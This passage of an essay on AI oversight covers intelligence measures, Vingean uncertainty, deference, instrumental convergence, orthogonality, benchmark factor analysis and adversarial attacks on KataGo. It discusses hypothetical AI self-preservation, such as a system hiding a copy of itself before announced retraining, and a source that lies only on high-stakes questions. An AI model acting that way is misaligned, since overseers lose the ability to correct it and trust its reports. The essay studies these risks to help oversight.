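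Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns rewards only at chess, and chess has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards scores higher, since it can learn a little almost anywhere. AIXI scores highest. It is a hypothetical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute *K* for every environment.

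An overseer who somehow learned that a system had a very high score would know that it does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, but would know much less about how it does in any particular complex environment. If describing an environment takes 100 bits, the system's performance there can change its score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments are more complex than this, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. The overseer lives in one environment, the real world, and describing it presumably takes far more than 100 bits.

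### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. Agent A does very well in the first environment and badly in the others, and agent B does the reverse. Two reference machines assign the same complexity to the first environment but differ by one bit on each of the other two.

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | *K* on machine 1 | *K* on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
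| First environment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second environment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 |
| Third environment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875, so B is more intelligent. On machine 2 the last two weights fall to 1/8 and 1/16. A now scores 0.4875 and B about 0.419, so A is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

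Legg and Hutter knew that *K* depends on the machine but thought this hardly mattered. Any general-purpose computer can run a program that imitates any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to every complexity. They expected the program to be short for reasonable machines. But in their formula *K* is an exponent, so a program of *c* bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^*c*, which is about a thousand for ten bits.

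Eight years later, Hutter himself and Leike showed how bad the problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They considered an agent that starts out nearly certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from a fixed routine. As long as the routine brings in a little reward, the agent sticks to it and so never discovers that this belief is false. They proved that for any routine a computer can follow, some reference machine gives AIXI this belief. If the routine is a bad one, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original measure. Scores also depend heavily on the machine used for scoring. On some machines the original AIXI scores almost zero, and on others doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

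The choice of machine does less harm when a system only makes predictions. A forecaster with odd beliefs about the weather sees each day's weather whatever she does, so the evidence gradually corrects her, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a guarantee for systems trained to predict, which keeps the same form when the machine changes. However, one of its constants grows as 4^*c*, which is about a million when *c* is ten bits.

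The most obvious of several attempted repairs is to allow only natural machines, such as those that need only a short program to imitate an ordinary computer. Leike and Hutter reply that someone then has to choose the ordinary computer. Besides, if the threat gives way only when the routine's expected reward falls below a thousandth, one of their bad machines needs a program of only about ten bits to imitate the good one.

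Another repair requires the machine to treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that certain symmetries in the complexities make the measure symmetric, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes symmetry as a requirement for choosing a machine. Symmetry prevents the most embarrassing result, in which an agent that does nothing scores near the top. If an environment and its mirror image, where high rewards become low ones, have the same weight, the scores of an agent that ignores its rewards cancel out, and it ends up in the middle of the scale. But many machines are symmetric, and the choice among them can still change how agents that do respond to rewards are scored.

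A third repair is to agree on a reference machine by convention, as people did with the metre. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests this in a related setting. However, changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, while switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer.

None of these removes the dependence, and Legg and Hutter, who invented the measure, now use it more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report they co-wrote on what might follow human-level AI, describes its use of the score as "not literal". It takes from the formula the idea of a continuum with AIXI at the far end, which real systems can approach but never reach. It places the start of superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts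 working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. This threshold is far easier to picture than a value of Υ and probably more useful to an overseer, but it still describes a superior mind by enlarging human abilities.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Overseers usually know more about a particular system than just that it is an agent. They may know what it is trying to do, which can be enough to predict the outcome of its actions.

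Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The general rule, which Arbital calls Vinge's Principle, is that people can't predict exactly what an agent will do in an area where it is more capable than they are. IBM's programmers built a machine that played better than they did, so they couldn't predict its exact moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat most opponents. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of an agent's actions than of their outcome.

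*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the principle into a proof by contradiction. A person who could always predict exactly what a superintelligence would do would be as smart as it is, but by definition no person is. The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. As Yampolskiy notes, people can still make statistical forecasts that are better than chance. They can also predict the easy moves, as a beginner can foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. And a system can be perfectly predictable in anything it doesn't need to do better than others, so requiring it to file a report every day at noon doesn't reduce its skill at chemistry.

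Arbital's main example shows that an observer can make the same predictions about two agents' moves but opposite predictions about their results. Suppose a human player writes down, for each position, the probability that Deep Blue will make each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any given turn, the player has the same expectations about both programs' moves, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

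She should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways, depending on which program plays it. Suppose the game is even and she notices a strange knight retreat. She thinks it has a 2% chance of being brilliant, which would give the program a 90% chance of winning, and a 98% chance of being bad, which would lower the program's chance to 10%. These odds assume that strong players take over both sides after the move. Deep Blue will play the retreat only if it is brilliant, so she gives it a 2% chance of doing so. RandomBlue also plays it 2% of the time.

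If Deep Blue plays the retreat, she should conclude that it is brilliant and that the program's chance of winning has risen from 50% to 90%. If RandomBlue plays it, the move was chosen at random, so she learns nothing about whether it is good. The retreat is still 98% likely to be bad, and the program's chance of winning falls to 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%.

When an assistant less capable than its overseer suggests an odd step, the step is probably a mistake, but when a far more capable system does so, the step probably serves the system's goal better than the obvious one would. That is welcome if the overseer shares the goal and alarming if not.

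However, even a small fault rate can make the surprise uninformative. Suppose a fault makes Deep Blue play the retreat in 2% of the cases where it is bad. When the player sees the retreat, the chance that it is brilliant is now only about 50%, and the program's chance of winning is back to roughly even. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later said that an odd rook move in the first game of the 1997 match came from a bug that made the program choose at random. Kasparov's side reportedly took it for a sign of very deep calculation. Overseers of present AI systems, whose abilities are uneven, should expect to face this ambiguity often.

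Predicting results also requires knowing the goal. Yampolskiy quotes a comment in which Bostrom argued that the world after superintelligence might be fairly predictable in outline, because people would create the first such systems and could influence the systems' values. Matter would then gradually be arranged in whatever way best satisfied those values, so someone who knew the values of the most influential people at the time could list a few likely outcomes. The argument depends on the creators giving a system the values they intend, which they might fail to do.

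### Errors that people can find

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent "efficient" if people know of no error in its choices that they could correct. An efficient agent can still be wrong, just as a share price may turn out to have been far too high even though an investor who couldn't tell beforehand whether it was too high or too low couldn't have improved on it. Efficiency also depends on who is looking for errors. Deep Blue was efficient relative to nearly every human player, but a modern chess program could find many of its mistakes.

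An agent's beliefs are efficient if nobody can predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low. Its actions are efficient if nobody can name a better way for it to reach its goal. Like enlargement, efficiency lets an overseer set a minimum on what a system can do. An efficient system will find any tactic that people can find, and it will anticipate any countermeasure they have already considered.

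Efficiency also lets overseers test their beliefs about a system's goal. Suppose a hospital runs a system that is supposed to get patients treated sooner. The managers expect that opening the operating theatres on Saturdays would help, but the system never suggests it. If the system is efficient, the managers are wrong about something. There may be no staff for Saturdays, or the system may be trying to shorten the waiting list, which is quicker to do by removing names than by treating people. With a less capable system, the managers could assume it had missed the option and not question their own beliefs.

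A reader of the Arbital page objected that many of the problems it describes are hard precisely when agents are not yet efficient and are better than people at some tasks but worse at others. This seems right. An overseer can reason clearly about a system that makes no visible mistakes, or about one that makes so many that people can check all its work. With a system in between, the overseer needs to know which areas it is efficient in. The overseer can find out only by looking for errors, and may find none because the search was poor.

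### Following a better-informed source

If a system knows more than its overseers, they may want to use its conclusions without understanding how it reached them. Suppose an inspector has to declare bridges safe or unsafe, and her own judgments would be right half the time. She can consult a source that is right about 90% of the time and is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability are true. If she adopts its answers, she should expect to be right about 90% of the time, even if she has no idea how the source works. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, her expected score per bridge rises from 0 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

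Philosophers have struggled to say exactly what such deference involves. The traditional principle, Reflection, is to adopt whatever opinion the expert has. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why this fails for a modest expert, one who isn't certain that she is the person to trust. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that her own judgment is the best available. Anyone who supposes that it *is* the best must be 100% confident of this, and so can't also adopt her 70%.

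Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own, much as someone might grant a power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, so the decisions still serve the goals of the person who defers. In one example, someone is undecided between two possibilities, and the expert would be 90% confident of the first if it were true and 80% confident of the second if it were true. Either way the expert is closer to the truth, so that person should hand over the decision even though the expert is modest. Dorst and colleagues prove that deference in this sense is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. It is also equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust, under which someone who learns that the expert's estimate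 of a quantity is at least *t* should also estimate it to be at least *t*.

Total Trust allows people to keep thinking for themselves. In a blog post based on the paper, *Local Trust*, a weather forecaster is slightly overconfident. When she gives a 75% chance of rain, it rains only 70% of the time. Someone who had to decide in advance whether to let her make all their umbrella decisions should still say yes, because she is much better informed. But they would do better to hear her forecast and correct it to 70%. Similarly, an overseer who knows something about a system's habits may improve on its answers, even on a subject where the system is far more capable.

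All of this concerns what an expert believes, whereas an overseer usually gets only reports. Suppose the inspector's source forms the same opinions as before but, with probability *q*, reports the opposite of what it believes. Her chance of being right is now

0.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.1 × *q* = 0.9 − 0.8*q*

When *q* is one half, she does no better than a coin toss. When *q* is 1, the source always lies and she is right only 10% of the time. This is not much of a threat, because once she notices it she can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time again.

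A source that lies selectively is far more dangerous. Suppose that 99 of 100 bridges are footbridges and the last carries a railway. A right answer gains the inspector 1 point on a footbridge and 1,000 on the railway bridge, and a wrong answer loses her the same amount. If the source is honest about the footbridges and lies about the railway bridge, she can expect to gain 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 points on the footbridges and lose 800 on the railway bridge. Yet the source's reports are right 89.2% of the time on average, almost the same as an honest source's 90%. To catch the lie, she would have to check the railway bridge herself or find a way to learn what the source believes without relying on its reports.

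Even with an honest source, she has to know that it is right 90% of the time. She can measure this on bridges that engineers have already tested. But a superior mind would be most valuable for questions that nobody can answer independently, and for those she has to assume that the source's accuracy carries over.

### When nobody knows the goals

Each of these methods works best when people know the system's goal. If they don't, they can try to infer it from the system's past actions. Arbital suggests looking for a short description of the results of those actions and treating it as a guess at the goal. Someone who had never heard of chess could watch Deep Blue for a while and work out that its games tend to end with the opponent's king trapped. But several goals can fit the same record. For example, a dishonest adviser who has not yet had a reason to lie has the same record as an honest one.

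People may still be able to predict something about a system's methods. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a huge alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. Even without knowing what the machine is for, engineers could tell that the cables carry power efficiently and that something intelligent probably designed them. Efficient wiring is useful for almost any purpose. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which generalises this idea, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The usual list, due to Steve Omohundro and Bostrom, includes staying in existence, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals unchanged. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the first of these with a robot that has to stay in operation to fetch coffee.

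Suppose a system has to choose between two doors, one leading to a single room and the other to a corridor with nine rooms. The system wants to reach one of the ten rooms, but an onlooker doesn't know which. If every room is equally likely to be the goal, the onlooker should expect the system to take the corridor 90% of the time. If the single room stands for being switched off and the other nine for things the system could do if it stayed on, the onlooker should expect it to avoid being switched off, even without knowing what it wants to do instead.

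The weak point is the assumption that every room is equally likely. Developers don't choose a system's goals at random, and if they have trained it to accept being switched off, the single room may be the most likely one. The number of rooms also depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes, since someone could just as well split the single room into nine.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to work out how an agent would tend to choose even if its desires were random. The paper finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's desires, and towards choices that keep more options open, as the corridor does. Gallow found no similar bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.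 Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that such arguments depend on an account of what it means for an action to promote a goal, and argues that neither of the two leading kinds of account supports the conclusion that superintelligence is dangerous.

A more specific criticism concerns the preservation of goals. The usual argument for it appears in Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Imagine an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Keeping its current goal will normally produce more, so it keeps that goal. Häggström allows for exceptions.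 If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it saw unless the first AI switched to preserving ecosystems, and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, the first AI would switch, because switching would produce more paperclips.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reply that an agent can drop a goal without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. The paperclip AI may pursue its goal perfectly well before dropping it. Afterward it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to do what the goal requires, and there seems to be no moment at which it makes a mistake.

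One reader of a forum post about the paper thought this was a dispute about words. Whatever people call it, the worrying kind of system is one that cares about something as firmly as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. The timing argument seems sound for goals that fade, as a teenager's ambition to be a drummer might. It is less convincing when the agent can see the change coming, which is the case overseers worry about most. If developers announce on Monday that they will retrain the paperclip AI on Tuesday, there is no timing problem on Monday, because the AI still wants paperclips all that day and hiding a copy of itself would lead to more of them.

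Instrumental convergence gives overseers a reasonable guide to what is worth testing for. A system with unknown goals might well resist changes to them or try to keep its options open. Overseers can't use the argument to reliably estimate how likely either behavior is in a particular system, because that depends on which goals training tends to produce.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Structural descriptions often lead to a larger argument, which Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

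Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, the fault Duns Scotus warned about with "wise". In the first premise it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. A mind with much greater general intelligence should be able to do so too, so it is not obvious that it could keep any goal whatever. A purely instrumental intelligence might keep any goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. Superhuman Go programs already exist, and they threaten nobody because they deal only with the board.

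The usual response is that a more powerful Go program would start to consider other things, and might realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon think the standard story limits these realisations arbitrarily. In that story, the program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. But it apparently can't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

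Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent program could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but considering a claim doesn't mean coming to believe it. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. For a program whose only goal is to win at Go, "bad" might mean "leads to fewer wins at Go". The claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, would then be false for that program, and a very intelligent program would recognize this.

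This answers the charge of arbitrariness only if "bad" means something different for each agent. Moral realists think there are moral facts independent of anyone's goals, and Häggström admits that his argument leaves some issues unsettled if they are right. Even if they are, a machine that knew the moral facts might not act on them. Müller and Cannon discuss this possibility, noting that Kant thought moral insight brings motivation with it and that Hume denied this. They reply that anyone who relies on the gap between insight and motivation has added a new premise and should defend it.

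A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post summarising the paper, also objected to the paper's version of the first premise. The commenter said that few people who worry about AI believe a superintelligence would *definitely* be out of control, and that the possibility is enough for a risk to exist.

Müller and Cannon are right that "intelligent" needs a fixed meaning. It can mean "able to reach its goals in a wide range of real situations, including ones where people try to stop it". A system that is highly intelligent in this sense would be hard to control, so the first premise is plausible. The second premise is then that such a system could have almost any goal. Its ability to reflect on its goals doesn't refute this, because reflection has to start from something the system already cares about. People revise their goals partly because they have many conflicting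 goals and can criticise one in light of the others. A machine with a single clear goal would have no other goals by which to criticise it.

We don't know whether real systems will be like that. Those that learn from human writing may end up with a jumble of aims more like a human's, and so might be more open to argument, for better or worse. Häggström thinks it is unclear how often a superintelligent AI would reflect on its final goals, and suggests that this may depend on how its designers build it. If so, overseers would have to study how a particular system behaves when its goals conflict, or when someone gives it a good reason to change them, because a definition of intelligence can't settle the matter.

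## Whether capability forms a single scale

Anyone who calls a mind "far more capable" or "beyond the human level" assumes that people can rank minds by capability, at least roughly. Enlargement relies on this assumption most, because enlarging an ability places the superior mind further along a scale that humans are already on. The other methods rely on it less, since an overseer can know that a system can't guess a random key, or that it is trying to win at chess, without ranking the system against anyone.

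### The linear model

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this assumption the linear model of intelligence. In its usual form, AI begins with narrow systems that do one thing well, broadens until it matches humans across the board, and then continues upwards to superintelligence. The model is about how capabilities rank, not how fast they grow. People who predict an intelligence explosion expect capability to grow faster and faster, but anyone who plots that growth as a curve still assumes the linear model, because the vertical axis is a single scale of capability.

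Part of their case is that "human level" is a poor reference point for a scale of intelligence. People keep changing what counts as human level. Chess seemed a high point of human intellect until machines mastered it, and then people decided that it required less intelligence than they had thought. The reference point is also vague. To place a system exactly, someone would have to list the kinds of cognitive task, weight them, test the system on all of them and combine the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine that this procedure gives a score of 3.56. A different list and weights would be about as plausible and could give a very different score, much as changing the reference machine alters the scores in Legg and Hutter's formula. The choice of humans is also arguably unprincipled, because it favours whatever one species happens to do well. People learn languages easily but struggle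 with abstract logic and can hold very little in mind at once. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard.

Someone could accept all of this and still believe that capability forms a single scale. The word "tall" is vague and depends on who is speaking, but height is still a well-defined quantity. So it matters more whether there is a single quantity behind the word "intelligence", and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there isn't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they call it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. But there are a great many goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. Even humans would fail at nearly everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

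Chilson and Schwitzgebel also draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have a number of specific intellectual abilities instead of one all-purpose ability. Gardner's view is not the strongest support available, because psychologists since Charles Spearman in 1904 have repeatedly found that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in human scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply more convincingly that a correlation found in one species is a poor guide to other kinds of mind. A language model can beat the average person on an IQ test and still lack most of the abilities that may go along with puzzle skill in people.

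In 2017, the writer Kevin Kelly made a blunter version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He pointed out that nobody can rank animals as different as an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also argued from engineering that no mind can be the best at everything, because every design involves trade-offs.

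Such trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, but more resources or better technology can improve everything at once. A modern phone is a better camera, calculator and map than a phone from 2005. Kelly's argument therefore doesn't rule out a mind that is better than people at every task. "Smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning for such a mind.

### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people at some things and falls well below them at others. Her examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, which developers would have to make *worse* at some tasks before they resembled a normal person. Many people expect AI to become like a normal human before it becomes superhuman, which Schneider thinks is a mistake. She warns that anyone waiting for a humanlike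 machine as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

A believer in the linear model could agree with her, since climbers can take different paths up a mountain and still all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to the top. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They call AI a strange intelligence, meaning one whose mix of strengths and failures does not follow the human pattern. Strangeness in this sense is a relation between two minds, so people are presumably as strange to octopuses as octopuses are to people.

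Chilson and Schwitzgebel also distinguish outward familiarity, which is acting as people do, from inward familiarity, which is doing so by the same means. A language model that writes like a thoughtful colleague is outwardly very familiar, but it may produce its sentences in a way that no colleague does. Its familiar prose encourages an overseer to form expectations that only a familiar mechanism would justify.

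Programs that label images give the clearest example of what this implies for testing. Researchers can alter a photograph of a strawberry so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program labels it a toy poodle. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. This finding counts against critics who concluded from such errors that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, a single bizarre failure or excellent result, on an IQ test for instance, is not evidence of how capable a system is in general.

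The advice seems right, but it leaves overseers with more work. If an adult couldn't count to twenty, an employer would worry about their ability to do many other tasks. If an AI system's failure is evidence only about very similar tasks, overseers have to run many more tests to learn as much.

### When the weights matter

The computer scientist Ivan Havel suggested treating every ability as an axis in a space of many dimensions, so that each mind is a point. Yampolskiy (2014) quotes the proposal in *The Universe of Minds*. Suppose there are only three abilities and three systems, each with scores out of 100. One judge gives mathematics a weight of 0.6 and the other two abilities 0.2 each. Another gives mathematics 0.2 and the others 0.4 each.

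| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Housework | Total for the first judge | Total for the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 20 | 66 | 42 |
| System B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 56 | 62 |
| System C | 95 | 75 | 65 | 85 | 75 |

The judges agree about every score but disagree about whether A or B is more capable. No fact about the systems could settle this, because the dispute is about how much mathematics should count. The judges must all rank C first, because it is better than both of the others at everything. To get the difference between C's total and A's, multiply C's lead in each ability by that ability's weight and add the results. Every lead is positive, so the difference is positive for any positive weights. C would also stay ahead if someone stretched one of the scales, for example by scoring mathematics out of 1,000.

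Complete superiority of this kind is rare when abilities are unrelated. If two minds are evenly matched on each of *n* independent abilities, the chance that one of them is better at all *n* is 2^(1 − *n*), or one in 512 for ten abilities. Even a mind with a 99% chance of being better at each of 100 independent abilities would have only a 37% chance of being better at all of them. Bostrom's definition sensibly requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, so a few exceptions make no difference unless someone weights them heavily.

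Being better at *most* tasks is a weaker condition and doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose that on three tasks mind X comes first, second and third, Y comes third, first and second, and Z comes second, third and first. Y then beats X on two of the three tasks, Z beats Y on two, and X beats Z on two. An overseer can still sensibly call a mind superior because it outperforms people at most of the tasks in question, but this compares two parties on a particular list of tasks and doesn't place either on a scale.

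### One number for many benchmarks

When abilities rise and fall together, how a single scale weights them makes little difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this, since they say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Abilities are strongly correlated among AI models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

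Correlations like these make it reasonable to try item response models, which psychologists developed for exams. In the simplest version, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on their ability minus the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Since abilities and difficulties share one scale, examiners can compare two candidates who answered different sets of questions, provided that enough other candidates answered questions from both.

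Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its *α* to 1. On that scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary harder benchmark with *D* = 2.5 and *α* = 3, it predicts 6% and 61%. The same gap in capability can therefore look small on one test and enormous on another.

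The formula fits well but not perfectly, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Capability also predicts METR's time horizons well, although Ho and colleagues estimated it without using information about how long tasks take people. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, built from 41 benchmarks.

The formula assumes the linear model instead of testing it. Because *α* is positive, a model with a higher *C* gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark, so the predictions never contain a reversal like the one between systems A and B. Reversals can appear only in the errors. Ho and colleagues found some there. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that tests recognising places in pictures. They state that no single number fully describes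 what a model can do. The result also still depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves roughly doubles its influence on the result, although the questions haven't changed.

Factor analysis is a more direct test. It estimates how much of the variation in a table of scores a single factor can explain, and whether further factors explain more than chance would. Ilić and Gignac (2024) ran an early large study, which Kearns (2026) reviews in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Later studies include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses a July 2026 snapshot of leading models.

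| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

All four shares are above the typical range for people. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first factor in its newer benchmarks captured only about half the variation, and an earlier study of 29 models found three factors. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks that are too small and too similar.

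### What a common factor leaves open

Some of the correlation comes from models improving over time. Suppose that two abilities are unrelated among models released in the same year, with a standard deviation of 5 points each, and that developers improve both by 10 points a year. Across five years of models, the yearly averages have a variance of 200, and differences within a year add 25. The correlation between the two abilities is then 200/225, or 0.89, even though knowing one would not help predict the other for models released in the same year.

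Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the trend. When Krakauer did this, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 75% to 60%, but with only 96 models, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. A strong common factor probably remains after the correction, but a leaderboard that mixes old and new models will overstate its strength.

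The models are also much less independent than people taking a test. They learn from overlapping collections of text, mostly with similar methods, and their developers know which benchmarks customers look at. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed over 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and noted that many were small variations on a few base models. Counting these as separate subjects makes the results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues compared different structures and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models get larger, their scores can improve on one benchmark while falling on another.

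Even a strong factor need not correspond to any single ability. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations can arise just because tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose each mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests will share 36 on average, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such tests, the first factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64% of the variation. This is close to what Ilić and Gignac found, even though the minds in this example have no general ability.

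A common factor within one group does not show that the same scale fits anything outside it. Among dogs, leg length, skull width and neck length tend to increase together, so a single number for size works well, but it would be useless for comparing a dog with a snake. Similarly, AI models could fall along one line while humans lie somewhere off it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, so what is hard for people evidently differs from what is hard for models. An overseer who learns that next year's model will score higher than this year's has learned something useful about the two models, but not how either compares with a person.

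A single number misses some of the structure in capability even among the models. Zhu left out four benchmarks of paid professional or similar work, one at a time, and predicted each one's scores from the others. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This gain is small, and reversed with some of the less accurate prediction methods. Krakauer removed the common factor and found that models unusually good at competition mathematics also tended to be unusually good at advanced science questions, but unusually bad at school arithmetic and short programming tasks. The sample was only 19 models, so the finding needs repeating.

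### How to beat KataGo

The most thoroughly studied example of strange intelligence is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary could query KataGo's neural network without limit but had no access to its internal workings. It trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

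The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained another adversary. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo did not detect the threat. This adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The same trick worked on other leading Go programs, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

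Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats every amateur. Ratings in games such as Go and chess work much like an item response model, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty, so the higher-rated player should be the favourite. No three ratings can fit these results. People could drop the adversary and rank everyone else quite well, but they would then leave out the opponent most dangerous to KataGo.

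KataGo proved hard to defend. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding examples of the ring attack to its training. KataGo then stopped losing to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary's win rate recovered to 92% with a small variation on the same attack. A later version of KataGo, trained on more such examples, still lost 56% of its games to a new adversary, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

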